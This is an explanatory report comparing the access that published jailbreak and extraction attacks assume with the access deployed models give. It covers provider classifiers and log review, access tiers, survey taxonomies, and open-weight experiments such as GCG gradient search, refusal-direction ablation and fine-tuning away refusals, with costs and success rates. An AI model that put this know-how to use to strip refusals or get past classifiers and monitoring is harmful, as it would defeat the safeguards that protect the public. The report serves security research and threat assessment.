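# How the Access That Published AI Attacks Assume Compares With the Access Deployed Models Give

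## What an attacker can see and change in a deployed model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on examples. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a company's network, and large providers often run other software around the model to block such requests. Researchers have published many attacks on these protections. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An extraction attack copies a model's weights, training data or abilities.

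Attacks differ in the access they need. Some need only a chat box. Others need the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word, a service for retraining the model, or a copy of its weights on the attacker's own machines. Most commercial customers get only a few of these, so whether a published attack matters for a given service depends first on what users can read and change through its interface.

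### One request, from account check to log review

When a developer sends a question to a commercial model through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another), the provider first checks who is asking, which models that customer may use, and how many requests they have left. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 needs no special approval, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to approved customers. An attacker can change little at this stage, except by opening more accounts or using someone else's.

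A safety classifier, a separate model, then screens the request and can block it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-step screen for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. First, a probe (a small detector) screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes whatever it flags to a second language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. The user sees neither verdict and can influence them only by choosing what to write. The provider has an advantage because only someone running the model can read its activations.

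The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z_i* is the logit of token *i*, the service turns the scores into probabilities:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, and lowering it shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest logits. If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 88% and 12% at *T* = 1, and about 98% and 2% at *T* = 0.5. The service draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A chat user sees the drawn tokens but not the logits or probabilities.

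A model's output can contain information that the user cannot read. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic, the Claude API returns that reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the user sends back with each new turn. Claude models released after August 2, 2026 also watermark their output with a statistical trace that, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only holders of a detection tool can find.

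An output classifier may stop an answer before it arrives or partway through a long job. In Anthropic's consumer apps, a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app notifies the user. The API by default returns a refusal with a category attached. From either response, an attacker learns that the attempt failed and can reword it. Blocks can also come late. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser engine over as many as 300 turns, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

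Finally, the provider may keep the exchange and review it later. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. The user sees no sign of this review until an account is closed or a trick stops working. The arrangement differs for some business customers, whom Anthropic is moving to a system that stores logs on the customer's own infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention.

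Among the safeguards along this route, trained refusals are part of the weights, so copying the weights copies the refusals too. Classifiers, account checks, interface limits and log review all run on the provider's machines, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

### The access levels

An access level is what an attack needs to read or change. Six levels cover most of the research.

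| Access level | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer | The question |
| Text with extra controls | The answer | Also the standing instructions, the sampling settings or the opening of the answer |
| Log-probabilities | Also the model's scores for likely next tokens | Nothing further |
| Fine-tuning | The retrained model's answers | The weights, indirectly, through training examples |
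| Gradients | How a small change in the input or weights would alter the output | The input, with that calculation as a guide |
| Full weights | Everything in the model | Everything in the model |

Some attacks depend on the extra controls at the second level. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A prefilled answer is a few opening words that the developer writes for the model. Because the model chooses each token based on all the text before it, an opening that already agrees to a request makes a refusal less likely. Providers have been removing some of these controls. Fable 5.1 accepts a system prompt but returns an error for a prefilled answer or a forced tool call, which is an instruction that the model must use a particular piece of outside software. It also rejects non-default sampling settings, according to LiteLLM, whose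 software passes requests on to many providers' models.

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the *p_i* above. An attacker can use them to see whether a change of wording moved the model slightly towards compliance, even when the model gives the same refusal both times. Users on OpenAI's developer forum, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message stating that the company's reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but users in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, report that GPT-5.1 did return them with reasoning switched off. These are users' reports about particular models, so an attack that needs log-probabilities requires checking each model.

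Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples. In a hosted service, the customer uploads the examples and the provider does the training without showing the customer the model's weights. Google Cloud says that fine-tuning its Gemini models adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the customer's labels.

A gradient shows which small changes to the input would make a chosen output more probable. To compute one, a researcher runs the model and then works backwards through its calculations. Attackers use gradients to search for jailbreaking text automatically instead of guessing at it. The calculation needs the weights, so in practice anyone with access to gradients usually has the weights too. They are still separate levels of access because a provider could compute gradients for an outside researcher and share only the results.

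Someone with the full weights can do all of the above without limit or observation, and can also retrain the model or edit it directly. The developer cannot take the copy back. Kembery and Reed (2024) single out downloadable weights for caution for this reason in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*.

The levels of access don't strictly build on one another, because seeing more of a model is separate from being able to change it. Log-probabilities show a user more without letting them change anything, while a fine-tuning service lets a user change the weights but may show them only text. A service can also grant part of a level. Fable 5.1, for example, lets users set the system prompt but not prefill answers. An attack that a paper calls "black-box", usually meaning that it works without a view of the model's internals, may therefore still need a control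 that a particular service has switched off.

### Volume, identity and bans

The number of queries an attacker can make is also part of access, and it can partly make up for a missing level of access. Someone without log-probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. For a model that answers directly, measuring a probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 samples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each way would cost $480, so money is not much of an obstacle.

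Getting noticed is probably the bigger problem for an attacker. Ten thousand near-identical questions from one account are easy to spot, and the provider can close the account. How much a ban hurts depends on how hard it is to regain access. An anonymous user can return within minutes with a new email address, while a company that went through vetting loses its access and perhaps its reputation. Attackers respond by spreading their questions across accounts, and Anthropic says that the people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake ones. Researchers seldom face this problem in laboratory studies, because they can't be banned from a model running on their own hardware.

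### Deployment tiers in December 2026

A deployment tier is a way of offering a model to a class of users. Six tiers matter for judging attacks. Kembery and Reed make a similar division. They call a way of opening up part of a model an "access style", and the set of styles a developer grants to its users an "access regime". They suggest that companies draw up a grid, with access styles along the top and user groups down the side, and use evidence to decide what goes in each cell.

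- **Public chat.** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available on subscription plans for individuals and teams. A user types and reads, and the provider writes the system prompt.
- **Developer API.** The same page offers Fable 5.2 to developers, directly and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Developers write their own system prompts, connect tools and automate their requests.
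- **Vetted-customer access.** Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
- **Provider fine-tuning.** Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers start a training job on a Gemini model.
- **Downloadable weights.** OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company published in August 2025, are an example. Anyone can run and alter them.
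- **Internal or stolen copies.** Developers keep versions that no customer gets. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's knowledge of biological weapons partly on a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful answers.

OpenAI is reducing access to fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start from May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to begin new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. But Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has extended training for current customers on two older models, the summer 2024 versions of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Some customers may therefore still be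 able to carry out attacks through fine-tuning, but only on models well behind the best.

### One model at two tiers

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they show how much can depend on the access tier alone. When Anthropic launched the fifth generation on June 9, 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It gave Mythos 5, with the relevant classifiers lifted, to a small group of partners that defend important software. (Both were offline for part of that June after a US export-control order.) The split has lasted through two updates, and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) described it for version 5.1 in September.

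Anthropic's tests indicate how much capability the classifiers block. One test asked models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with the browser's outer defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable's cyber classifiers flag a request, succeeded in 8.8%. A member of the public who asks Fable 5 for this kind of help should therefore get roughly the Opus result, but anyone who evades the classifiers could get something close to the Mythos result without being vetted. Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks in the company's launch tests, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those runs. The results show that the classifiers detect such requests, but not how well they detect disguised ones.

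Access can also vary by subject. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. Interface rules can differ between tiers too. Fable 5.1 checks whether a user has edited the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's encrypted reasoning, but Mythos 5.1 does not.

What each access tier allows also changes over time. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1 lets users at every access level look for vulnerabilities in source code, though requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. In biology, the company started with a very broad classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and has since narrowed it. Anthropic describes this work as balancing false positives, where the classifier fires on harmless content, against false negatives, where it misses content it should catch. The newer biology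 safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. A jailbreak result against Fable 5 from June therefore applies to one configuration of its classifiers, and may be weak evidence about the version on sale in December.

### Jailbreaks and the three kinds of extraction

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give a forbidden answer or take a forbidden action. Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which get the model to do one cyber task, from universal ones, which unblock most or all cyber tasks. The company worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one doesn't have to start again for each new task. Other testers use different thresholds for "universal", so the term is hard to interpret unless the threshold is stated.

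Extraction attacks target the model itself, and the three kinds need different access. Parameter extraction recovers weights, or facts about them, from a model's responses. More precise numerical output gives the attacker more information, so access to log-probabilities matters a good deal. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce passages it memorised in training, which may include private or copyrighted text. It can work with plain text output alone. Extraction of abilities works mainly by distillation, in which the attacker collects many of a model's answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains another model on them.

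Safeguards against one kind of attack do not necessarily help against another. A classifier can judge a request for a nerve agent harmful from that request alone. A distiller may send ten thousand ordinary programming questions that are each identical to an honest customer's, and are harmful only as a set. Defence against distillation therefore relies on account checks, comparison across requests and hiding the model's reasoning. Anthropic says its check on edited conversations blocks a known method of extracting that reasoning. The check applies at first only to new API accounts, so older accounts keep the access that the method needs.

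### When an attack applies

An attacker can carry out an attack as published on a given tier only if the tier grants everything the attack needs. An attack that needs a prefilled answer won't work this way on Fable 5.1, but the access it needs is available on any model whose weights the attacker can download. Attacks by gradient search are ruled out on every hosted service that returns only text. Distillation through ordinary questions is possible on a developer API if the attacker can make enough queries before a ban. Even where a tier grants the necessary access, the attack may not succeed, since a classifier may still catch it.

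When a deployed model doesn't give the access an attack needs, an attacker has two ways around the problem. The first is to develop the attack on a model that does give that access, usually an open-weight one, and then try the finished text on the closed model. This is called transfer, and its results vary widely. The second is to steal the weights, which moves the attacker from the most restricted tier of access to the least restricted and avoids the provider's classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, and named stealing the weights as one way to do it. The company did not think such states were making this a priority.

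## How published surveys sort attacks by access

The main surveys and catalogues of AI attacks, produced by researchers and standards bodies, all discuss access, but they define it in different ways. They mostly sort attacks by the attacker's goal or the technique used, so a reader who wants to know which published attacks apply to a particular service usually has to work out what access each one needs.

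### What the surveys count

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), at the security company Palo Alto Networks, made one of the largest counts of published attacks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*. They had a language model list the attacks in 932 papers from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, which produced 6,366 entries. The researchers merged these entries into 2,521 groups and sorted the groups into 507 types. They added 106 of those types by reasoning about what an attacker could try, and no paper in the collection mentions them. Jailbreaking accounts for 1,350 of the groups, and attacks that extract information account for only 84.

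The team then placed each type in a grid of four targets by six techniques. The targets are a model's safety training, the tools it controls, the information it holds and the availability of the service. Each technique gets around a particular defence. Obfuscation, for example, gets past input filters, and persuasion gets past trained refusals. Of the 507 types, 377 (74%) target safety training.

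Iyer and colleagues checked how much of the grid the standard benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests 18 ways of jailbreaking a model. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether a model that uses tools will follow instructions hidden in outside data. Together, the three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. These three and three other benchmarks all omit attacks that disrupt a service or exploit a model's internals.

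The exact fraction is somewhat uncertain because the boundaries between cells are partly a matter of judgement. One of the six covered cells, for hidden instructions that steal information, contains no attack type in the team's own taxonomy. A second language model that reclassified 200 of the attacks chose the same cell 80.5% of the time. Even so, the gap in testing is too wide for such disagreements to eliminate.

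The researchers used access mainly to decide which attacks to count. They kept attacks that someone carries out through the model's input, without the weights or the training pipeline, and left 414 types of training-phase attack out of the grid. An attack can meet that condition even if its inventor needed the weights to prepare it. The best-known case is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply when a user adds it to a request. It appears under 29 names in 376 of the papers. Iyer and colleagues classify GCG by the string it produces, so it falls under obfuscation, along with encodings that anyone could type by hand. You therefore can't tell from an attack's cell in the grid whether the attacker needed a copy of a model.

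MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems at each stage of an operation. ATLAS treats getting access to a model as a separate tactic, meaning an attacker's aim at a given stage. The routes to access range from full knowledge of the model's internals to using a product that contains the model. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a joint project with companies, and a move to monthly updates.

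ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, using three grades defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. These grades separate laboratory results from recorded misuse, which a count of papers can't do.

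### One attacker, several labels

The usual labels for access are white-box, grey-box and black-box. White-box means the attacker can see everything, and black-box is roughly the opposite. Two of the main surveys set the boundaries between these categories differently.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its taxonomy of attacks in March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by type of system, stage of the life cycle, goal, capability and knowledge. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on jailbreak prompts, divide attacks first into black-box and white-box and then by method. Applying the two sets of definitions to three ordinary attackers gives these results:

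| Attacker | Vassilev and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Has downloaded the weights but never saw the training data | Grey-box | White-box in the main division, grey-box by the fuller definition |
| Reads log-probabilities through an API | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tunes through a hosted service and sees only text | Black-box, with "model control" | White-box, if uploading examples counts as access to training |

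The first row matters most because most research on open-weight models fits it. Developers who publish weights often don't release the training data, so on a strict reading very little of that research is white-box. MITRE D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, has an entry called *Full AI Model Access* that requires the architecture and parameters but not the training data, so the same attacker would count as white-box under it.

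The labels also describe what an attacker can see but not what they can change. The NIST taxonomy handles this better than most because it classifies capability separately from knowledge. For generative models it lists four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of outside material that the model will read, and control of the model itself. It also notes that query access varies with whether the user can adjust settings such as temperature and whether the service returns log-probabilities. But its "model control" covers both public fine-tuning services, where the provider can refuse a job, and downloadable weights, where the provider can't block changes to the model.

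MITRE D3FEND's definition of *LLM Jailbreak* is broader still, covering both clever prompting and changes to a model's weights or safety mechanisms. A definition this broad groups together evidence from attacks that need different access. For example, PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists references on multi-turn conversation, gradient search, fine-tuning and editing the model to remove refusals under one "demonstrated" grade. Of these, only multi-turn conversation can be carried out entirely in a public chat window.

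Several other conditions are missing from the three labels altogether:

- **Query budget.** Ten questions and ten million questions are both black-box. Hong and colleagues do record the number of queries among the attacker's capabilities, along with limits on time, computation and money.
- **Identity.** Vassilev and colleagues mention identity checks only as a defence. ATLAS includes setting up accounts as something attackers do. Neither says how many accounts an attack would use up.
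- **The system prompt.** An attack that works on a bare model may fail once a developer's instructions come first. Attackers can sometimes learn those instructions, since the NIST taxonomy cites work in which a few fixed questions recovered over 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.
- **Defences around the model.** Someone may know a model's weights perfectly and know nothing of the classifiers that a provider runs in front of it. The NIST definition of white-box can take in knowledge of defences, but a paper that tests only the bare weights leaves them out.

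Hong and colleagues complain that public collections of jailbreaks rarely record the attacker's capabilities, what an attack requires the attacker to know about the system prompt, or the attack's cost. They propose machine-readable profiles to state these assumptions. They compare seven earlier surveys and credit only one with treating the threat model (what the attacker can know and do) as a dimension. Yet their own collection, JailbreakDB, has the same gap. Its 445,752 jailbreak pairs of system and user prompts are labelled by jailbreak status, source and tactic, but a defender can't tell from a tactic label whether the attack needed gradients or ten thousand queries.

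### Two attacks coded in full

Unlike GCG, Crescendo is an attack that the NIST taxonomy describes as a conversation. The attacker opens with harmless-looking messages, reads each reply and moves step by step towards the forbidden subject. People first did this by hand, and a later version uses a second language model to write the messages. GCG needs two columns because an attacker targeting a closed model builds the string on one model and uses it on another.

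| | GCG: building the string | GCG: using it on a closed model | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Gradients of a model the attacker holds | Text answers | Text answers, after every turn |
| Can change | The input | The question | The questions, turn by turn |
| Queries the provider sees | None | As few as one per attempt | Several per attempt |
| Identity at risk | None | One account | One account, for the whole conversation |
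| System prompt | The attacker chooses it | Usually hidden | Usually hidden |
| Defences in the way | Trained refusals | Also classifiers and log review | Also classifiers and log review |
| Other needs | Hardware to run the model | A string that transfers | Patience, or a second model |

"White-box" describes only the first GCG column. An attacker can finish the work in that column before the provider can notice, and the provider's account checks and query limits don't slow it. In the second column, the attacker has no more access than any other customer, and the result depends on whether the attack transfers.

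"Black-box" describes both the second GCG column and Crescendo, but they call for different defences. A GCG string usually looks like gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text may catch it in a single message. Crescendo's early messages look like ordinary conversation, so a filter that judges them one at a time has little evidence of an attack, while a classifier that reads the whole exchange has more. The label therefore doesn't help a defender choose between a filter for unnatural text and a classifier that reads the whole exchange.

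### Comparing jailbreaks by naturalness and computing budget

Older research on image classifiers compared attacks under a shared limit on how much an attacker could change each pixel, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues from a 2025 security workshop, argues that jailbreak research has no comparable standard. The limit made sense for images because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the classifier's answer without causing an error. It doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input looked like.

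One substitute would be to give every jailbreak the same two budgets, one for how unnatural its text may be and one for how much computing it may use. The usual measure of unnatural text is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

*PPL* = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ_i log *p*(*x_i* | earlier tokens) )

where *p* is the probability that some reference model gives to each token. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. If every token had a probability of one in 10,000, it would be 10,000. The computing budget would count the arithmetic operations an attacker spends on finding the attack, including those on the attacker's own machines.

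Both limits correspond to real constraints. Vassilev and colleagues list perplexity-based filters among the defences for deployed models and note that some attackers' search methods already aim for low-perplexity text. Under a strict perplexity limit, a plain GCG string would probably fail while Crescendo would pass easily, a difference that is hidden when the two are compared on success rate alone.

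The budgets would leave out a major requirement, human skill. Rando and colleagues report that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs, often through role-play, persuasion or long conversations. A jailbreak that took an expert a week to write has natural text and uses almost no computing, so it would appear to take almost no effort. The perplexity limit also matters only where a provider filters for it, and nobody does that on downloaded weights.

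### Do research attackers resemble real ones?

Some of the evidence suggests that researchers study attackers with more access than real ones usually have or need. In version 5.1.0, from late 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* grades manual modification of inputs (trial and error by hand) as "realized". It grades optimisation with full access to the model, automated search through an API, and transfer from a substitute model as only "demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's copies of the entries on access likewise grade API access as "realized" and full model access as "demonstrated".

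These grades are weak evidence about chatbots in particular, because ATLAS covers image classifiers and other AI systems too. They also depend on somebody noticing the attack. MITRE points out that an attacker with a copy of the model can work offline, where detection is hard, so such incidents will be under-recorded. The grades can lag behind real attacks. Version 5.1.0 rates copying a model through its answers as only "feasible", although Anthropic reports that people already do this to its models.

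Rando and colleagues describe how researchers have come to assume that attackers have more access. In older work, the strongest attacker could see a classifier's weights but not alter them, because an attacker allowed to retrain the classifier could make it useless. A jailbreaker doesn't mind some damage to the model as long as it still gives the harmful answer, so researchers now study attackers who fine-tune a model or prune it (delete some of its weights). Rando and colleagues call the resulting threat models "overly strong" in research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

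Their main complaint, though, is that such open-ended problems are hard to define, solve and measure. They also present the opposing view, that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security. That view seems right for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune or prune, but it is much less convincing for a public chat service.

The traditional defence of generous assumptions is that they test the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, and they point to a long record of defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then fell to stronger ones. The logic is simple. Let *A* be the attacks open to a chat user, *B* the attacks open to someone with the same model's weights, and *s* an attack's success rate. Anyone with the weights can also type questions, so *A* is part of *B* and

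max_{a∈A} *s*(*a*) ≤ max_{b∈B} *s*(*b*)

A model that withstands every attack in *B* also withstands every attack in *A*. But researchers can only measure the best attack they found, which may be much weaker than the strongest one possible. For image classifiers the gap was small, because gradient search worked very well. Rando and colleagues argue that for language models, the search is inefficient and close to random. A low success rate for a gradient attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will withstand a persistent person using a chat box. A high success rate may not carry over to chat either, because the attack may need access that chat users lack, or a classifier may block it.

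The other argument for worst-case research is that its findings last longer. Interfaces change from month to month. Fable 5.1, for example, no longer accepts prefilled answers, and a provider can restore a control as easily as remove it. Closed services may also change without notice, which prevents other researchers from repeating a result. Researchers can still check a finding about a fixed set of published weights, and the finding would still apply if someone stole a closed model and ran it without its classifiers.

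Rando and colleagues accept that layers of defences outside the model protect users, but worry that such systems are too opaque to test rigorously and may hide rare, serious failures. They want authors to state whether each paper studies a real-world vulnerability or a scientific question, and reviewers to judge it accordingly. For much of this literature, which of these a paper studies depends on the deployment tier. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals exposes a practical weakness in an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but the same experiment on a model the public can reach only through chat is a study of how deep the safety training goes.

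## Experiments on models whose weights can be downloaded

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can look for an input that gets past its refusals, or change the weights so that the model stops refusing. Researchers have done both on many open-weight models, and changing the weights is usually less work.

One formula covers much of this research. Let *x* be the input, *θ* the model's weights and *y* an answer the attacker wants. The attacker tries to minimise the loss

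*L*(*x*, *θ*) = −log *p_θ*(*y* | *x*)

which is the same as making *y* as probable as possible. Gradient-guided search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a better input. Fine-tuning keeps the requests fixed and adjusts the weights. Removing a model's "refusal direction" also changes the weights, but by a direct edit that doesn't minimise this loss.

### Searching for an input with gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GCG attack. It sets *y* to just the opening of an answer, where the model agrees to the request, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The attack program adds a string of 20 tokens to the request. At each step it uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that look likely to lower the loss, tries 512 single-token swaps and keeps the best one. Over 500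 steps it tries about 256,000 inputs, all on the attacker's own hardware.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested GCG on two small open models of the time. With a separate search for each request, Vicuna-7B made a reasonable attempt at 99 of 100 harmful tasks and Llama-2-7B-Chat at 56. A single string built on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84 with Llama-2. GCG doesn't change the weights, so the model loses no ability, though its answers under a jailbreak can still be poor.

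### Removing the refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in this space that largely controlled whether the model refused.

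To find it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model, averaged the internal representations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gives a candidate for each layer and each of several token positions. The researchers kept the candidate that best switched refusals off and on in a small validation set without changing much else. Writing *r̂* for *r* scaled to length 1, they then removed that component from every representation *h*:

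*h′* = *h* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *h*)

In two dimensions, if *r̂* points along the first axis, the point (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Applying the same subtraction once to the weight matrices that write to these representations makes the change permanent. Adding the direction to a model's activations instead made the model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga.

The edit needs no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Later tools need less hardware, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) describes one that processes a model in pieces, using less than 8 GB of graphics memory.

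The system prompt affected the edited Llama-2 70B much more than Qwen 72B. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Llama-2 complied with 4.4% when given its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 62.9% without it. Qwen's rates were 78.0% and 79.2%, respectively. Anyone who downloads the weights also chooses the system prompt, so the figures without the default prompt are the relevant ones for downloaded models.

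The edited models lost little ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before the edit and 79.8% after it. Its score on school mathematics fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

Benchmarks like these can miss other side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and edited versions of two newer models on a decision task. The originals never refused across 10,800 decisions, but the edited versions still behaved differently. The same edit made one model express less confidence and the other more.

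### Refusal removal on current models

Practitioners call this kind of edit "abliteration", and by 2026 they had several versions. Some remove more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach, finding that 11 categories of refusal correspond to distinct directions and that some refusal components remain after an ablation. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) doesn't use directions. It adjusts each chosen weight matrix until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless requests, while keeping the harmless outputs steady.

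ARA's developer claimed that the older, direction-based edits increasingly fail on new models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this on five pairs of older and newer releases, with the same search budget of 100 trials for every method. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. These are the results for the newer model in the four main pairs:

| Model | Released | Refusals before editing | After the least effective edit | After the most effective edit |
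|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | December 2025 | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% |

A tuned version of the single-direction edit from 2024 was the least effective edit on all four models. A tester who tried only that edit would have concluded that Gemma 4 was immune, but ARA removed nearly all of its refusals. Newer models weren't consistently harder to edit. After direction-based edits, the newer Olmo's refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, while the two Mistral models had about the same rate.

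An attacker can try every method and keep the best result, so the last column is the most relevant, though even it overstates the models' resistance to attack. Young also tested edited models that others had already published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, and both scored within a point of the originals on average ability.

The individual figures are rough. Young ran each main edit once, and repeat runs on smaller models suggest a standard deviation of about 9 points. Nobody checked the automatic judge against human readers on edited models.

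A model can also refuse less without gaining much dangerous ability. Young cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but a security-task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Such an edit gives access to what the model already knows, so a model that is weak at hacking remains weak even if it never refuses.

### Fine-tuning away refusals

Fine-tuning for this purpose uses ordinary training. The attacker collects requests *x_i* with compliant answers *y_i* and adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss

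Σ_i −log *p_θ*(*y_i* | *x_i*)

By 2023 several teams had shown that a modest amount of such training undoes a model's refusals with little loss of ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a 40-trial search to find the best settings for each attack.

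They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. The score measures quality, so 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of attempts worked. They counted only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Under that limit, at least one attack took every model above 0.74.

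Jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples framed with a jailbreak prompt, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 average for plain fine-tuning of all the weights. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness while its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded complies with harmful requests but can give little useful help. Papers that report only how often a tampered model complies may count some models like this as successes.

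People can also do this by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data raised harmfulness scores too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in its own tests of models trained to follow instructions.

### Why clever prompts matter less here

Arditi and colleagues compared their edit with GCG on HarmBench, using each model's default system prompt. On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests and GCG on 79.5%. On Llama-2 7B, the edit succeeded on 22.6% and GCG on 34.5%, but the edit's success rate rose to 79.9% without the system prompt. For these figures, GCG ran a separate search for each request, whereas the edit is made once and then applies to any prompt.

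The two attacks may work through the same mechanism. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that GCG's laborious search produced an input string that strongly suppressed the refusal direction, which the edit suppresses directly. They checked only one model and one string.

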